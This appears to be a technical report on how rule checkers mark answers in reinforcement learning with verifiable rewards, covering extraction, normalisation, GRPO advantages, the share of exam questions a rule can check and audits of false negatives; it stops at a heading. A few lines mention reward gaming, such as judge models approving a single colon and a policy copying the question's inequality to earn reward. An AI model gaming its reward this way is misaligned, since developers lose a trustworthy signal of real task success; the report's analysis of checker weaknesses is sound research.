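# The limits of checking exam answers by rule, and training models on open-ended answers

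## How does a rule check an exam answer?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models on questions with recorded correct answers. The model answers each question several times, a program compares every response with the recorded answer, and the training step makes the responses that passed more likely. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, instead relies on a reward model, a second network that predicts which response people would prefer. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name RLVR to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and credit DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with making the method popular.

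Whether a rule can check an answer depends on the kind of answer. One line of code can compare "C" with "C", but no line of code can compare two essays on the causes of the First World War, and many exam answers fall somewhere between the two. In this report, the *reference answer* is the answer recorded as correct. A *rule checker* is a fixed program that extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. The *policy* is the model in training.

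### Types of exam answer

*ARB* (Sawada, Paleka and colleagues, 2023) is a test built from bar exam practice questions, medical school admission tests, and university mathematics and physics problems, with a marking procedure for each kind of answer. For multiple choice, a program compared the chosen letter with the key. For numbers, it stripped any units and accepted a value within 1% of the reference answer. For algebraic expressions, it renamed the variables to a default set and tested whether the two formulas were equivalent, a procedure the authors call error-prone. Humans marked answers in set notation and proofs, and the authors with mathematical training read the proofs one by one. Where a problem asked for several things, the human markers gave half credit to a response that got at least half of them right.

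The same logic extends to the other kinds of answer found in exams:

| Answer type | Example of a reference answer | What a program would have to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Option letter | C | One character with another |
| Number | 0.5 | Two values, within some tolerance, and their units |
| Expression | $x^2 + x$ | Two formulas, for equality at every value of the variable |
| Short phrase | "mitral valve" | Two meanings ("bicuspid valve" names the same part of the heart) |
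| Several parts | a date, a place and a cause | Each part with its counterpart, in whatever order, plus a policy on partial success |
| Proof | a page of argument | Each step with what the earlier steps allow; the reference proof is one valid route among many |
| Essay | a model answer or marking scheme | Relevance, evidence and quality of argument; there is no text to match |

Fixed programs handle the first three rows reasonably well. Short phrases are harder. A program can match the words or a list of synonyms, but whoever writes the list will leave some out. Answers with several parts vary in difficulty. If the parts are all numbers, a program can compare them as a set and ignore the order, but if they are a date, a place and a cause, each part can be as hard to check as a short phrase. Comparing a proof or an essay with a reference answer is the wrong way to check it.

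Ease of marking also affects which questions end up in a dataset. In *ARB*, 973 of the 1,207 problems are multiple choice, partly because these are easier to grade, according to Sawada and colleagues. They also generally avoided short-answer questions with algebraic expressions as answers, because no marking scheme could allow for every equivalent form. So a dataset built for automatic marking is a poor guide to what exams usually contain.

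### Extract, normalise, compare

For example, the reference answer to a probability question might be 0.5. The policy writes a page of working and ends with "so the probability is 1/2", with the fraction inside the "boxed" command of LaTeX, the typesetting language models usually use for formulas. The response is correct, but whether it earns a reward depends on three steps.

The first is extraction. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a free checking library that many training projects use, tries a list of text patterns in order, from the most specific (a formula in a recognised format) to the vaguest. If a pattern matches in several places, the library tries the last match first, which makes sense because final answers tend to come at the end. Here it finds the fraction in the box. Other extractors are stricter. A public leaderboard for open models used to require the exact sentence "Final answer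 is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists responses that failed because they lacked this sentence, including one that ended with the correct number of cars in a box. Under that extractor, the response ending in 1/2 would have scored zero without its answer being compared with the correct one.

The checker then normalises the answer by removing the box and stray spaces and rewriting common variants in one form. For example, 10% becomes 0.1, "x = 1" becomes 1, and "10 cm" becomes 10. A parser turns the resulting text into an object that SymPy, a Python library for algebra, can manipulate. The response becomes the fraction one half and the reference answer becomes the decimal 0.5. Normalisation can discard information that matters. If "10 cm" becomes 10, then "10 m" presumably does too. Stripping units also doesn't help the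 checker match a correct answer given in different units. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as a pair that rule checkers have trouble matching, along with $0.5\pi$ and 90° in geometry.

The third step, comparison, can go three ways for this response.

- String matching compares the characters. "1/2" and "0.5" have none in common, so the response gets 0.
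- Numeric comparison evaluates both sides and looks at the relative gap, $|0.5 - 0.5| / 0.5 = 0$. That is within any tolerance, so the response gets 1.
- Symbolic comparison subtracts one side from the other and simplifies. One half minus 0.5 is zero, so the response gets 1.

One half is an easy case because its decimal is exact. If the response is 1/3 and the reference answer is 0.333333, the difference is 1/3,000,000 rather than zero, so only a numeric comparison with some tolerance will accept the answer. The expressions $x(x+1)$ and $x^2 + x$ need a symbolic check instead, because they have no single numeric value to compare, but their difference simplifies to zero. A tolerance can also accept wrong answers. A 1% margin around 0.5 accepts 0.504. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited a checker with a much tighter relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand and found that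 it accepted 10,001 where the reference answer was 10,000, which would be a bad mistake in a counting problem.

Developers tend to combine comparisons because each misses things that another catches. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open reasoning models, describes a reward function that tries a direct string match first and uses *Math-Verify*'s full comparison if that fails. *CWM* (2025), the report on an open model for research on code, describes running two separate checkers and accepting an answer if either one does. One is *Math-Verify*, and the other generates a set of equivalent forms for each answer, through rewriting, simplification and numerical evaluation, then checks whether the sets overlap. Combining checks this way can only increase the number of accepted answers, both right and wrong.

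These choices rarely look important in the code. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, TorchRL, includes a reward for competition mathematics that compares answers symbolically if the optional package *Math-Verify* is installed, and otherwise strips the spaces and compares strings. The response ending in 1/2 should therefore get a reward of 1 on a computer with Math-Verify and 0 on one without it.

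### From verdict to training

In RLVR, the checker's result is the reward. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, the reward program checked the model's mathematical answers against the correct ones, and a separate reward encouraged the right format, according to the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*.

A bare 0 or 1 leaves out how hard the question was. A pass on a question that the policy always gets right carries little information, while a pass on one that it nearly always fails carries a lot. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training algorithm that DeepSeek introduced, deals with this by comparing responses to the same question. The policy samples a group of $G$ responses, the checker gives each a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes an *advantage* for each:

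$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, so the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it is never zero.)

If 4 responses in a group of 8 are correct, the mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each correct response gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = +1$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.5)/0.5 = -1$. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the four correct responses and lowers it for the tokens in the other four. A clip on large changes and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model keep any single update modest. All tokens in a response share one advantage, so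 a pointless digression in a correct response gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

If only 1 of the 8 responses is correct, the mean drops to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.33. The correct response gets about +2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. When a share $p$ of the group passes, a passing response gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failing one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so rarer successes get larger advantages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, describes a bias caused by dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all responses to a question agree and so makes the advantages larger. Some developers drop the division for this reason, though the textbook notes that doing so gives less weight to hard questions with a few correct responses, which may be among the most useful.

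When all 8 rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a central weakness of 0-or-1 rewards. If the checker rejects every correct phrasing of an answer, the question has the same effect on training as one the policy can't solve.

A checker can also fail on only some of the correct responses. In the earlier group with 4 correct responses, if one of them ends in 1/2 and the checker only matches strings, only 3 responses pass. The correct response that failed gets an advantage of about −0.77 instead of +1, so the update makes the policy less likely to write it again.

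### Why developers use rules, and the names for their errors

Rules remain appealing despite all this, largely because they cost little to run. Even a small run with 10,000 questions and 8 responses to each needs 80,000 verdicts per pass through the data, which is too many for human markers. A rule checker can produce that many on ordinary processors. Xin's audit collected 307,420 verdicts on five machines without graphics chips. Rules are also repeatable, since the same program gives the same verdict on the same text as long as the underlying software doesn't change. Xin had to keep one parsing component at the same version because the checkers behaved differently under others.

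The remaining attraction of a rule is that confident, well-organised prose has no effect on whether two numbers are equal. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi report that some language models acting as judges have approved responses consisting of a single colon. They describe rules' resistance to gaming only as a widespread assumption, and the design of *Math-Verify* suggests that its developers don't fully share it. When the reference answer is an interval such as $(1, 2)$, the library by default rejects the response $1 < x < 2$, although the two mean the same thing. Hugging Face explains that a model could otherwise earn the reward by copying the inequality it was asked to solve.

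That choice trades one kind of error for another. A *false negative* is a correct response that the checker marks wrong, like 1/2 under string matching. A *false positive* is a wrong response that the checker marks correct, like 10,001 for 10,000. On mathematics, rule checkers mostly make false negatives. Huang and colleagues found that more than 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct.

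"Correct" here refers only to the final answer. When Sawada and colleagues read GPT-4's work on physics problems with symbolic answers, they found that 28% of the answers were correct but only 12% of the responses had correct reasoning throughout. A rule checker would reward all 28%. Whether correct answers with faulty reasoning count as false positives depends on what the developer wanted to reward. Gupta and Joshi argue that they do if the aim was valid reasoning.

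*Recall* is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct responses accepted}}{\text{correct responses accepted} + \text{correct responses rejected}}$$

If 50 responses are correct and the checker accepts 45 of them, recall is 90% and the false negative rate is 10%. Wrong responses don't affect either figure, so a checker that accepted every response would have 100% recall.

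*Coverage* is the share of questions whose answers are of a kind that a rule checker can handle. An exam with 40 multiple-choice questions, 30 numerical ones and 30 essays has a coverage of 70%, regardless of the checker's recall on the 70 questions it can handle. Usage varies between papers, and Xin applies the word to the share of inputs on which a checker returns any verdict, rather than crashing or running out of time.

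## What share of exam questions can a rule check?

The most quoted estimates of the share of questions a rule can check are 60.3% for mathematics and 45.4% for a mix of subjects. Both come from *Crossing the Reward Bridge* by Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), a preprint from Tencent AI Lab and Soochow University on extending RLVR to subjects such as medicine and economics. The figures seem fine as a rough indication that rules leave out many questions, but they are hard to use for anything more precise because the paper never explains what was counted. In other exams the share ranges from 0% to 100%, and much of that variation has little to do with what the questions ask.

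### Two percentages without a method

The figures appear in one sentence of the preprint's introduction, where Su and colleagues attribute them to an analysis of "real-world exam questions". In the first version, from March 2025, the qualifying answers are "single-word numerical values or expressions". In the second version, they are "single-term numerical answers", with the same two percentages. Su and colleagues give no sample size or breakdown by subject or school level, and don't say whether a person or a program sorted the answers.

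The two phrases describe different sets of answers. The number 0.5 qualifies under both, but the formula $3x$ is an expression, not a number, so it seems to qualify only under the March wording. A recount with a new definition would almost certainly have changed the percentages, so the authors probably changed only the wording, and it is unclear which definition they applied.

Neither phrase matches what rule checkers can do. Symbolic comparison can handle $x^2 + x$, which has two terms. A program can also compare a pair of numbers, such as the preprint's sample answer "2.67; 1.73", the two safety factors of a retaining wall. Option letters are the easiest answers to check, and they aren't numerical. This suggests that the percentages are too low as estimates of coverage. But they could be too high if the count of "single-word" answers included words like "photosynthesis", for which a rule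 would need a list of synonyms.

Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) left both percentages, including the 60.3% figure, out of the peer-reviewed version of *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, which they presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In the abstract, they describe the applicability of rule-based verifiers only as "surprisingly narrow even in structured domains". They don't explain the omission. Reviewers may have asked how the percentages were calculated, or the sentence may have been cut in editing.

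### What the authors probably counted

The preprint uses one dataset for mathematics and another for everything else. The two percentages presumably describe these datasets, although the authors don't say so.

For the mathematics set, Su and colleagues collected 773,000 Chinese question-and-answer pairs under licence from educational websites. After translation into English, the reference answers in the test samples average 33.7 words for elementary school, 36.3 for middle school and 53.9 for high school. The average is 1 word in GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, and 1.3 words in MATH, a set of competition problems. According to Su and colleagues, the school answers often mix the result with an explanation or cover several sub-questions, and they follow no layout that a program could use to find the result.

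These lengths sit awkwardly with the 60.3%. The three test samples are the same size (3,000 pairs each), so the overall average is about 41.3 words. If 60.3% of the answers were a single word, the remaining 39.7% would have to average

$$\frac{41.3 - 0.603 \times 1}{0.397} \approx 103 \text{ words.}$$

That's possible, since a worked solution to a high school problem with several parts can easily run to 100 words. But a collection in which most answers are bare numbers doesn't fit the authors' description very well. They may instead have separated each result from its explanation and counted the results. In that case, 60.3% is the share of questions that have a short numerical result, and the share of reference answers that a rule checker could use without changes would be lower, perhaps much lower.

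The multi-subject set is ExamQA, with 638,000 college-level questions in at least 48 subjects. Subject experts wrote the questions and answers for exams, originally as multiple choice in Chinese. Su and colleagues deleted the wrong options, kept the text of the right one as the reference answer, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, translate everything into English. The resulting answers are about four words long, according to the limitations section of the paper's conference version.

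If the 45.4% refers to numerical answers in ExamQA, it looks too high. GPT-4o-mini also sorted the test questions by subject. Among those it could place, the largest subjects were basic medicine (9.9%) and law (9.2%), with mathematics at 4.6%. Su and colleagues also drew a random sample of 5,000 ExamQA questions to check translation quality, and 1,580 of them (31.6%) were in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Many of those surely don't have numerical answers, and even if they all did, the total would fall well short of 45.4%. Economics and management questions would add some numerical answers, as would the 16% of questions that GPT-4o-mini couldn't classify. Still, it seems more likely that the 45.4% includes one-word answers of any kind, such as the name of a disease.

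None of the four ExamQA answers that the authors print as examples is a single number. One is the pair of safety factors, and the others are "Self-awareness guidance", "Production of ATP and [H]" and "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding". The word count would also depend on the language. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, and a term that a Chinese reader would treat as one word can become two in English, such as "mitral valve". The authors don't specify whether they counted before or after translation.

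### The same question can be checkable or not

ExamQA's questions were originally multiple choice, so a rule could check all of them by comparing letters. When Su and colleagues deleted the options, the share a rule could check fell from 100% to 45.4%, assuming the figure does describe this dataset. The subject matter and the correct answers stayed the same. We can therefore learn very little from the 45.4% about how much of a college exam a rule can mark, because it describes the questions only after this conversion.

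Deleting the options can also leave a question with more than one right answer. One ExamQA item asks which physiological processes can occur, in the light, in two kinds of leaf cell in wheat. The reference answer is "Production of ATP and [H]". Respiration also occurs in both kinds of cell, so a student who wrote "respiration" would be right but wouldn't match the reference. Another item quotes a passage from the *Tao Te Ching* and asks the student to complete a sentence beginning "Laozi's view here". The reference answer is that it denies the decisive role of practice in understanding, but a good philosophy student could complete the sentence in many ways. A better checker wouldn't help much with items like these, because only the options ruled out the other answers.

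This may partly explain models' low scores on the converted set. Su and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, matched the reference answer on 22.6% of the test questions. Random guessing would score 25% on questions with four options. They attribute the low scores to difficulty, which is probably part of the reason, but some of the answers marked wrong may well have been reasonable answers to questions that no longer had only one.

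The way a mathematics answer is written can hide a result that a rule could easily check. The conference version includes an example from WebInstruct, a set of questions and answers taken from the web. The question is whether $3y = 9x$ is a direct variation (a relationship of the form $y = kx$) and, if so, what the constant is. A student could simply write "yes, 3", but the reference answer is a short paragraph that defines direct variation and rearranges the equation before giving 3. A checker that looks for a number at the end might find the 3, but one that compares whole texts would fail to match the two answers.

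The baseline rule in Su and colleagues' preprint passed a response only if it contained the reference answer. That works when the reference answer is "12", but when it is a 40-word explanation, the model being trained would have to reproduce it word for word. For the same problems with the same correct results, a dataset builder who stores only the final value could report that the rule can check nearly 100% of the questions, while one who stores the textbook's worked solution could report a share close to zero.

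### Counts from other exams

Other datasets come with actual counts of question formats. None of these counts uses Su and colleagues' criterion, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they show how much the share can vary between datasets.

At the high end are Taiwan's national exams. For *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) assembled 7,121 questions from three series of entrance exams, two general and one for technological and vocational education, covering 2024 to 2026. Lin's software sends the questions that need judgement to a language model for grading. These fall into four groups, according to how much marking guidance the exam board published:

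- 32 have no guidance, or only a reference answer.
- 105 have one criterion with two levels, so the answer either meets it or doesn't.
- 116 have one criterion with three or more levels.
- 57 have two or more criteria.

The groups add up to 310 questions, or 4.4% of the corpus. Lin doesn't give a total for the questions that go to the model, but the four definitions cover every case, so 310 should be all of them. The other 96% or so, presumably mostly multiple choice, don't need a judge.

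The 4.4% is an average over very different exam papers. Lin picked 24 of the 310 questions for an experiment on grading, including two from papers on Chinese writing, worth 25 and 21 points. A rule couldn't mark any of a paper made up only of questions like these. Eight of the 24 questions, all essays or translations, have no official answer for a rule to compare with. Four others ask for drawings. Two of those are in the all-or-nothing group, so a program can't necessarily mark a question just because it has only two possible marks.

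The contrast between exams is starker in Japanese finance. *JFinBench*, a benchmark by Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026), splits 267 problems from the 2026 editions of six certification exams into 321 separately graded units. Of these, 193 are multiple choice, 87 are short answers, 18 are answer forms and 23 are essays. All 93 units from the accountants' exam are multiple choice, even though it is officially called the "short-answer" exam. The 40 units from the tax accountants' exam are 17 answer forms and 23 essays. A developer who kept only the multiple-choice questions from *JFinBench* for training would have plenty on accounting and auditing but none from the tax accountants' exam.

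However, counting only multiple-choice questions as checkable is very strict. The two bookkeeping exams in *JFinBench* also have no multiple-choice questions, but most of their answers are amounts of money, which a rule can easily compare. If short answers count as checkable, coverage across the benchmark rises from 60% to 87%. Answer forms are harder to classify. A program could in principle compare their blanks one at a time, but each form has up to about 40, and many depend on one another. If forms count as well, coverage reaches 93%, and only the essays are left out. All three figures describe the same 321 units, and each is defensible.

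The 87% figure is probably too high. Sugiura and colleagues used a language model to mark the short answers because some are terms rather than amounts, and a legally equivalent phrase should also be marked correct. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a rule to find the chosen option and fell back on a model when the rule failed.

University finals seem to fall in the middle. In *From Human Days to Machine Seconds*, Drori, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 646 question parts from twelve machine-learning finals at MIT, Harvard and Cornell. They labelled the answers by type and reported 98 multiple-choice, 84 numerical, 81 expression and 204 open labels. They wrote checkers for the first three types using string matching and text patterns. By that count, 263 of the 467 labels, or 56%, are for answers a rule can check.

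These figures count labels rather than questions, and a part that asks for a number and then an explanation gets two. (The total is one less than the 468 parts that don't depend on an image. Double labels should make it higher, so some parts may have no label.) The authors also write that most of the questions are open-ended, which seems to contradict their count, since only 44% of the labels are open. They apparently use "open-ended" more broadly there, because they include questions that call for mathematical manipulation. A student has to produce the answer to such a question from scratch, but if the answer is a formula, a program may still be able to check it. Taking "open-ended" to mean "a rule can't check it" would therefore give a figure for coverage that is far too low.

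All of these counts treat multiple-choice questions as checkable by definition, which assumes that the answer key is correct. Mendonca (2024), in *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 Vision on Brazil's National Undergraduate Computer Science Exam*, gave the model the 2021 computer science paper of ENADE, a federal exam for Brazilian undergraduates that has both open and multiple-choice questions. Where the model still disagreed with the official key after a second look, a panel of computer scientists reviewed the question and found that some questions were vague or ambiguous. A rule can still check whether an answer to such a question matches the key, but the result is only as reliable as the key.

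### Counting questions and counting marks

A count by question gives a one-point blank the same weight as a 25-point essay. Whether counting by marks lowers the share a rule can check depends on the exam, even though essays tend to carry more points than multiple-choice questions.

In the machine-learning finals, by contrast, questions that a rule can check make up a larger share of the marks (72%) than of the labels (56%). Drori and colleagues found that, among the parts that don't depend on an image, questions with multiple-choice, numerical or expression answers carry 594 of 830 points. That averages 2.3 points for each checkable answer ($594/263$) and 1.2 for each open one ($236/204$). These averages are rough because the labels and the points may not cover exactly the same parts. One plausible reason for the gap is that many of the open labels come from requests to explain the previous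 answer, which may be worth only a point or so each.

The share also varies widely between papers in the same course. At MIT, checkable answers account for 99% of the points in the autumn 2017 final (69 of 70) and 60% in the autumn 2018 final (37.5 of 62). The share also varies by topic. It is 93% for questions on convolutional neural networks (a type of network mostly used on images) and 34% for questions on choosing between models.

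These figures exclude the 30% of points that depend on an image, because the language models tested couldn't read images. Including a diagram in a question doesn't affect whether a rule can check the answer, so the share for the complete exams could be anywhere from 50% (if all of the image questions are open) to 80% (if none are).

In Taiwan, rules can probably check a smaller share of the marks than of the questions. The 24 questions that Lin selected are worth between 1 and 25 points each. A question that needs a judge is worth about 8.7 points on average, when each group's average is weighted by the group's size in the corpus. Lin doesn't report points for the other 6,811 questions. If they were worth 2 points each, the 310 judged questions would carry about 17% of all marks, and at 3 points each, about 12%. These estimates are rough because they rest on only six questions per group,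 which Lin chose for an experiment and not to estimate marks. At most, they suggest that the 4.4% of questions that need a judge may well carry three or four times that share of the marks.

*JFinBench* has no common scale of marks, but its scoring has a similar effect. Sugiura and colleagues average the scores within each exam and then weight all six exams equally, which lowers the multiple-choice share from 60% to 42%. The share drops because almost half of the multiple-choice questions come from the accountants' exam, which counts for only a sixth of the overall score.

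For training, the share of questions is usually more relevant than the share of marks. GRPO compares rewards only within a single question, so a 25-mark essay gets no extra weight unless the developer adds it. The share of marks is the better measure of whether a program could grade an exam.

In either case, a low share doesn't necessarily mean that a developer will run out of questions. Taken at face value, 60.3% of the school mathematics set is about 466,000 questions, and 45.4% of ExamQA is about 290,000. Both are far more than the 30,000 that Su and colleagues used in each of their main training runs. The bigger worry is that a developer who filters by format ends up with fewer explanations, translations and legal arguments, and that this loss would be hard to notice from the number of questions alone.

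The table lists the counts, including the one for ARB. The percentages for Su and colleagues are based on the assumption that they counted the two datasets in their preprint.

| Exam or dataset | Unit counted | What counts as checkable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese school mathematics, Su and colleagues | Question | Single-word or single-term numerical answer | 60.3% |
| ExamQA with its options | Question | Option letter | 100% |
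| ExamQA without its options, Su and colleagues | Question | Single-word or single-term numerical answer | 45.4% |
| Taiwanese national exams, Lin | Question | Anything that doesn't go to a model judge | 96% |
| *JFinBench*, Sugiura and colleagues | Graded unit | Multiple choice | 60% |
| *JFinBench* | Graded unit | Multiple choice and short answers | 87% |
| *JFinBench* | Graded unit | Everything except essays | 93% |
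| *JFinBench* | Graded unit, with the six exams weighted equally | Multiple choice | 42% |
| Machine-learning finals, Drori and colleagues | Answer label | Multiple choice, number or expression | 56% |
| Machine-learning finals | Point, in parts without images | Multiple choice, number or expression | 72% |
| ARB, Sawada and colleagues | Problem | Multiple choice | 81% |

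## How often does a rule reject a correct answer?

Huang and colleagues found that common rule checkers reject about 7% to 14% of correct responses to mathematics questions with short answers, and 42% to 65% of correct responses to general science questions. The checkers very rarely accept a wrong answer on either kind of question. Other audits of mathematics checkers found broadly similar rates, though some of the percentages people quote from those audits measure something other than the share of correct answers rejected.

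### Recall on ordinary datasets

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets used for RLVR and collected 2,000 model responses per dataset. GPT-4o labelled whether each response agreed with the reference answer. To test these labels, two people marked 1,000 responses, including 200 to science questions. Their marks agreed closely with GPT-4o's labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

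The study compared three checkers on the responses of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The checker in verl, a popular training framework, mostly compares strings. Qwen-Math's checker and *Math-Verify* can also compare formulas symbolically. The table shows each checker's recall, with a simple average over the four mathematics sets.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Mathematics average | General science |
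|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

*Precision*, the share of accepted responses that are correct, was at least 0.99 on every mathematics set and at least 0.98 on science. The paper's introduction gives an average recall of 86%, which matches the string-based checker but understates the recall of the other two. The science questions come from WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects like physics and finance. Tools for comparing formulas can be expected to do badly on these questions, but a recall of 0.47 is very low for a checker that many people use by default.

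Recall also falls as the model answering the questions gets stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on the responses of two R1-style reasoning models and was clearly higher on those of weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions that only the stronger models can solve. The questions a weak model gets right are mostly easy ones, which tend to have answers that a rule can parse. If this pattern holds, recall would be even lower for today's much stronger models.

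A smaller test gives a similar result. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat a checker's mistakes as noise in the reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, their rule checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. If that is a percentage of all 500 responses, the checker rejected 52 correct answers. Some responses were presumably wrong, so recall would be below 89.6%. With 400 correct responses, for example, it would be 87%.

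As an example of a false negative, Cai and colleagues give a checker rejecting 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3. A string comparison would make the same mistake with 0.028672 and 448/15625, which are exactly equal. But whether a checker makes this mistake depends on how the developer configures it. In Xin's audit, Math-Verify accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions in its default LaTeX mode and rejected all of them when set to read plain expressions only.

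### The audit of 226,000 rejections

The survey by Gupta and Joshi also cites an audit that looked only at rejected responses. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model generate four responses to each problem in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of over 250,000 problems. They kept the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but that Prime Verifier, a widely used rule checker, marked wrong.

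Xu and colleagues then had two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok 3 mini, check every rejected response. They counted a response as correct only if both models marked it correct, and 87,000 responses (38.5%) met that standard. They read 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models on one, but don't report a similar check of the responses that one or both models marked wrong, so the true number of false negatives may be somewhat higher.

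The 38.5% figure is the share of rejections that were mistakes, which differs from the false negative rate because it leaves out the correct responses that the checker accepted. *TinyV* nevertheless claims in its abstract that over 38% of model responses suffer from false negatives, and Cai and colleagues repeat the figure in a diagram as a false negative rate. The share of mistaken rejections also depends heavily on the policy. If a policy always answered correctly, every rejection would be a mistake, even with an excellent checker.

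We can estimate recall from the same data. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems is about a million. If nearly all of them had a boxed answer, Prime Verifier accepted about 774,000, and if those were all correct, then

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{774{,}000}{774{,}000 + 87{,}000} \approx 0.90.$$

If a tenth of the responses had no box, the estimate would drop only to 0.89. So although 38.5% sounds much worse than 10%, the audit's results agree well with Huang and colleagues' figures.

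The mistakes cluster on certain questions. The 87,000 false negatives fall on 40,000 questions, an average of about 2.2 of the four responses to each. Gupta and Joshi cite another study that found a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight responses to the same question, although the difficulty of the questions may explain part of it. A recall of 90% therefore probably means the checker works almost every time on most questions and fails repeatedly on a minority.

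Coverage and recall together give a rough idea of how much a rule misses. If a rule can attempt 60.3% of school mathematics questions, and accepts 93% of the correct responses to those, it will reward

$$0.603 \times 0.93 \approx 0.56$$

of all correct responses, assuming that the policy is equally good at the questions the rule can't attempt. The two numbers come from different data, so this is only an illustration. The result is probably too high, because the 60.3% presumably describes Chinese school questions, and the worst source in Xu and colleagues' audit was CN_K12, a set of such questions, where more than half of the rejections were mistakes.

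### Four checkers on equivalent answers

Xin measured false negatives without asking a person or a model what was correct. The method was to take 4,990 reference answers and rewrite them in ways that can't change their meaning, for instance by adding a space or using a different LaTeX command for the same fraction. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is then a mistake by construction. The four checkers accepted these shares of the rewrites:

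- 95.2% for a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project
- 87.3% for a cascade that tries string, numeric and symbolic comparison in turn
- 79.9% for Math-Verify in its default LaTeX mode
- 53.8% for Math-Verify set to read plain expressions

The ranking is a little misleading because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite that it claims to handle. The string normaliser's score therefore excludes 2,696 sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejected. If every checker is scored on the same 31,266 rewrites, using the numbers in the paper's appendix, the normaliser and the cascade both accept about 87%, Math-Verify's default mode accepts 80%, and its plain mode accepts 42%.

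Unlike the others, the cascade never rejected an equivalent answer, but it crashed or otherwise returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. If the training code gives a crash a reward of 0, the crash affects the policy in the same way as a rejection.

Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures in Math-Verify's default mode. For example, it accepted $\frac{1}{2}$ in LaTeX but rejected the same text with a full stop after it. Xin concludes that the main problem is tidying up text, not parsing difficult mathematics, which means most of the failures should be easy to fix. The 93% figure is partly a result of the test's design, since about half of the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation. Math-Verify failed about as often on sets (37.5%) as on whitespace and punctuation (37.2%).

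Real responses don't contain these variants in the same proportions, as Xin acknowledges. That probably explains why Math-Verify did much better in Huang and colleagues' test, since a model rarely puts a full stop or a line break inside the box. The audit is more useful for finding where checkers fail than for estimating how often they do.

### Why correct answers fail

Xu and colleagues sorted the false negatives in their audit into seven classes with 31 subtypes, using Grok 3 mini to assign the labels. Differences in language were the most common cause, followed by formatting and notation. The table has an example of each main cause across the audits.

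| Cause | Reference answer | Correct response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | $\frac{1}{2}$ | "The answer is $\frac{1}{2}$" | Xin |
| Notation | $C_n^4$ | $\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{24}$ | Huang and colleagues |
| Units | $\frac{\pi}{4}$ | 45° | Huang and colleagues |
| Order of a set | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) | Xu and colleagues |
| Language | "Any odd number of participants" | "odd" | Xu and colleagues |
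| Incomplete reference answer | 6.46 | 84/13 days | Xu and colleagues |

Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can shift a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points. When Xin put "The answer is" in front of correct answers, three of the checkers accepted only 28% to 49% of them. The 38.5% figure excludes failures caused by a missing box, because Xu and colleagues removed those responses before counting.

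A better program can often handle differences in notation, units and order. $C_n^4$ is the number of ways to choose four things from $n$, so a program with that definition can expand it and compare the formulas. For the set of pairs, it can ignore the order of the pairs but not the order inside each one, because (6,3) and (3,6) are different solutions. It can convert 45° to radians, but if the response is just "45", it needs the question to determine whether degrees were implied.

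Answers in words are harder for a rule to check because their meaning can depend on the question. "Odd" is a complete answer if the question asks how many participants there can be, but a rule checker normally compares the model's answer with the reference answer without using the question.

People could also disagree about whether some of the rejected answers are correct. One subtype covers rounding, and its example is 1.3% for 1.27%, which a teacher who had asked for two decimal places would mark wrong. Any false negative count therefore depends partly on how leniently a person or model labels the answers.

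### When the reference answer is at fault

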